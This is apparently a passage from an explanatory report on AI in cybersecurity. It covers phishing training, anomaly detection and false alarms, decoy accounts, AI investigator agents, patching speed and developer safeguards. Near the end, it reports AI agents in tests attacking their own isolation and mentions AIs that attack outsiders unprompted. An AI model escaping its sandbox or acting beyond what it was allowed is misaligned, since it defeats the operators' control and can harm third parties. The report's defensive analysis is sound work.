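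The result was weak partly because people ignored the training. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within 10 seconds, and in fewer than a quarter did the employee formally complete the training. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish such exercises may be more careful anyway. The hospital's compulsory annual course did no better, as employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for more than a year.

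Earlier results were even less encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues found that 801 employees who received voluntary training after a click went on to click on at least two emails in all, compared with 647 of those without training. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up, found a slight benefit from training, but emails that only warned of consequences worked equally well. Lain and colleagues concluded that the useful part of the training was the reminder, and they warned that training can make employees overconfident.

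All these tests counted clicks on links. A careful reader can often spot a false link, but the request to the warehouse manager contained no mistakes. Training might do more good if it taught people to follow a procedure, such as always calling the technician, instead of judging whether a message looks suspicious. The experiments did not test that, or measure whether training made people report suspicious emails more often, which could be valuable even if the click rate stayed the same.

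Email filters remove most malicious messages before staff see them. But UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month, and HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) points out that even a filter with a 99.9% success rate could let roughly 15,000 malicious ones through. If employees clicked on 2% of those, they would click 300 times a month.

### Unusual behaviour and false alarms

Once an intruder is inside, a company can look for behaviour that is unusual for the account, such as a clerk's account opening thousands of files at night. This can catch intruders who use real passwords and no malware. Kutscher recommends it because attackers now change their tools and addresses too often for lists of known ones to be enough.

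Attacks are very rare compared with ordinary events, so even when detection software is accurate, almost all of its alerts can be false. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Suppose a company records a million events a day and its software wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones, producing about 1,000 false alerts. If one event that day belongs to a real attack, and the software flags it, investigators have to find it among 1,001 alerts. At five minutes each, they would need more than 80 hours to check one day's alerts.

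An attacker who imitates the staff makes the problem worse. Suppose the software scores each event for strangeness, and the scores of innocent events follow a bell curve. A clumsy intruder's actions typically score about five standard deviations above the average, while those of an intruder who copies the staff's usual hours and habits typically score about two. The company chooses the score at which the software raises an alert.

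| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Chance of flagging the clumsy action | Chance of flagging the imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 97% | 14% |
| 1% | 10,000 | Over 99% | 37% |

The company can use the strictest setting against the clumsy intruder and check 100 alerts a day. Even if it checked 10,000 a day, it would miss the imitator's action more than half the time. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, and real work includes more odd events than a bell curve predicts.

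An intrusion usually involves many actions, and software can add up the alerts for each account. Suppose a company has 5,000 accounts and 1,000 false alerts a day, so an innocent account gets about one alert in a five-day week. An imitator who takes 30 actions that week will add about four. If the alerts fall at random, only about 18 innocent accounts will have five or more, and the intruder's account has about a 60% chance of reaching that number too. Eighteen accounts are few enough for people to check. However, false alerts are not really random, because the same employees repeatedly travel or work late, and a patient attacker can spread the 30 actions over several months.

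It is important to keep logs for a long time. Mandiant's investigators found that spies had typically been inside a network for 122 days before anyone discovered them, and some intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so they couldn't see how such an intruder got in.

Defenders also have little time to act, as the FBI warned in its alert on ARTEX. Mandiant found that the typical time between one criminal group breaking in and another taking over the access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher therefore advises companies to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent. But a team that gets 1,000 false alerts a day can't do this unless the company reduces the number or lets software respond to some of them, for example by disconnecting a machine.

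### Decoy accounts

A company can create a decoy account that appears to belong to, for example, a payments administrator, and leave its password where an intruder might find it. No employee has any reason to use the account, so almost any attempt to sign in deserves attention. The company can use false documents or a false server in the same way.

Decoys work well against the AI agents that researchers have examined so far, because these agents tend to try everything they find. Symantec captured one criminal agent's instructions with a decoy server. An intruder who has studied the staff is harder to catch this way. If a decoy administrator account never receives email, has no meetings and approves nothing, an AI that has read the company's calendar may notice that it is fake. The company can invent a routine for the account, but this takes work, and the false history has to look genuine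 when the AI compares it with real ones.

### AI agents as investigators

AI could help by investigating each alert. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two simulated companies. The larger one had more than two million recorded events, including innocent late-night work, business trips and failed logins that resembled attacks. The researchers, who work for a security company, added attacks from a library of 74 scenarios. Each AI agent received a short alert and had to search the records and report what had happened.

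With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the agents found 82 to 88% of the addresses and other traces that the attackers left. But only 61 to 72% of the traces they reported belonged to the attack, so about a third were mistakes. In a real company, such a mistake could lead someone to block an innocent employee's account. The agents did better than a fixed series of searches that experts had designed, and tripling the number of misleading events hardly affected them. Amouyal and colleagues still think it would be difficult to let agents with this error rate work unsupervised.

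The agents were weakest against attackers who behaved like staff. In one type of scenario, a thief diverts invoices by sending believable emails over several weeks. The agents noticed the first suspicious event but then lost track of what followed, so they reached only 38 to 75% of the conclusions a competent investigator should have reached. They also had trouble with employees who used their own passwords to steal files.

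Every alert in the test had an attack behind it, so the test does not show how well the agents would have dismissed 1,000 false ones. It also does not yet compare the agents with human investigators, who might miss the slow invoice fraud too.

### Faster patching

Patching, or installing a software maker's fixes, protects against the most common way in, which is through software flaws. Attackers used software flaws to start 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Patching does not stop an attacker from deceiving an employee, but it makes it harder for an attacker who has done so to move to other machines.

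Companies now have less time to do it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws. Attackers used 141 newly disclosed flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that the monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18. Zero-days rose from about 8 to 11 a month, so flaws that attackers began to use only after disclosure rose from about 2.5 to 7. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to turn fixes and announcements into attacks more quickly, the work that exploit_agent automated. They also caution that a few campaigns can change such small monthly counts.

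Companies may have only days to install an update after a flaw is disclosed. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, and one group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. A company that installed updates once a week could have been too late to stop any of them. Such speed seems to be common. The figure in the title of Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, comes from the security company Rapid7.

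Patching cannot help before a fix exists. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that 29% of the flaws attackers were first seen using in 2025 came under attack on or before the day of disclosure. This figure, from the security firm VulnCheck, is much lower than the share of zero-days in Google's count, probably because VulnCheck followed 884 flaws, including some that were years old. Once a zero-day has a fix, prompt patching protects against everyone who copies the first attacker.

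Nobody can install every fix at once. Software makers and researchers disclosed 10,740 flaws in August 2026, twice as many as in January. But attackers have used only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. A company can therefore protect itself fairly well by first fixing flaws that are already under attack and those on machines that can be reached from the internet.

### What AI developers can do

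Companies that run AI models can watch for customers who use them for attacks. Google uses classifiers (programs that check requests for signs of misuse), trains some protections into the model, and disables malicious accounts. A company's records can also reveal a whole campaign, as they did with GTG-1002, but by then the operators had already broken into several organisations. A banned customer can also open another account or buy stolen access.

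Developers face a base-rate problem too, because a penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request. One solution is to restrict the strongest cyber abilities to vetted users, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, so that the developer does not have to guess a stranger's purpose from a prompt. Vetting can fail if someone steals a vetted user's credentials, which are more valuable because they unlock restricted abilities. It can also exclude defenders when they urgently need help. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack on their company, commercial models refused to help, and applying for special access might have taken longer than the analysis. Security teams would need to get approval before an emergency.

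Bans and vetting don't work on open-weight models, because anyone can run a downloaded copy without an account or a provider. The developer's last real chance to prevent misuse is before release, when it can test the model and decide whether to publish the weights. Restrictions on closed models still delay attackers, and the head start this gives defenders may be the best argument for vetting. If AISI is right that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, vetted defenders have roughly that long to use a new model to find and fix flaws before criminals have something similar.

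Isolating tests from real networks protects against a different danger, an AI that attacks outsiders without being told to. Testers can copy the tools agents need onto the test network beforehand, so that it needs no internet connection. They also need to assume that agents will attack the isolation itself, as agents did at OpenAI.

Someone must also be ready to stop the test. AISI's staff stopped theirs within an hour of an alert, whereas OpenAI's staff let theirs continue after the alert of 27 June. Isolation works for open-weight models too if the person testing them chooses to use it, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who wants the model to break out.

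### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

People who think AI favours defenders point out that a software maker can search its own code for flaws before anyone else does. Google uses an AI agent called Big Sleep to find flaws and a tool called CodeMender to fix them. Google's researchers report that half of the flaws probably found by AI would let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws, although this is largely because researchers direct their AI at important software. Cloud companies can often repair their own systems without customers having to do anything. Defenders may also be getting better at noticing intruders. In 52% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, the victim found the first evidence itself, up from 43% a year earlier.

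Those who think AI favours attackers reply that a flaw, once found, must still be removed from every machine. Each public fix gives attackers something to study, and they need only one organisation that is slow to install it. For example, an AI working for defenders found the BeyondTrust flaw, and attackers benefited within days. An attacker can also accept an agent that fails against eleven out of twelve targets, but a defender cannot accept an investigator that wrongly accuses someone in a third of its findings.

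Counts of exploited flaws leave it unclear whether AI is good at finding new ones for attackers. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the small rise in zero-days suggests AI is not yet good at finding important new flaws. He thought it less likely that attackers were finding many and keeping them secret. But a later report from Google counted 22 zero-days in August, nearly three times the monthly average for 2025, according to Help Net Security. One month is too little to establish a trend. Kutscher attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures rather than AI.

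So far, attackers seem to have gained more than organisations that are slow to update, which include many small companies and most owners of industrial equipment. Large software makers that can find and fix flaws and distribute the repairs themselves may have gained more than their attackers. The balance could change if fixing flaws becomes as automatic as finding them.

Against attacks that use staff habits, the defender has an advantage even without the better model. The company with the 200 payments already has the log and the emails, so it can find its end-of-quarter exception before an intruder does and appoint a deputy approver for those two days. An intruder who later read the old records would expect to need one approval on those days, but the system would require two.
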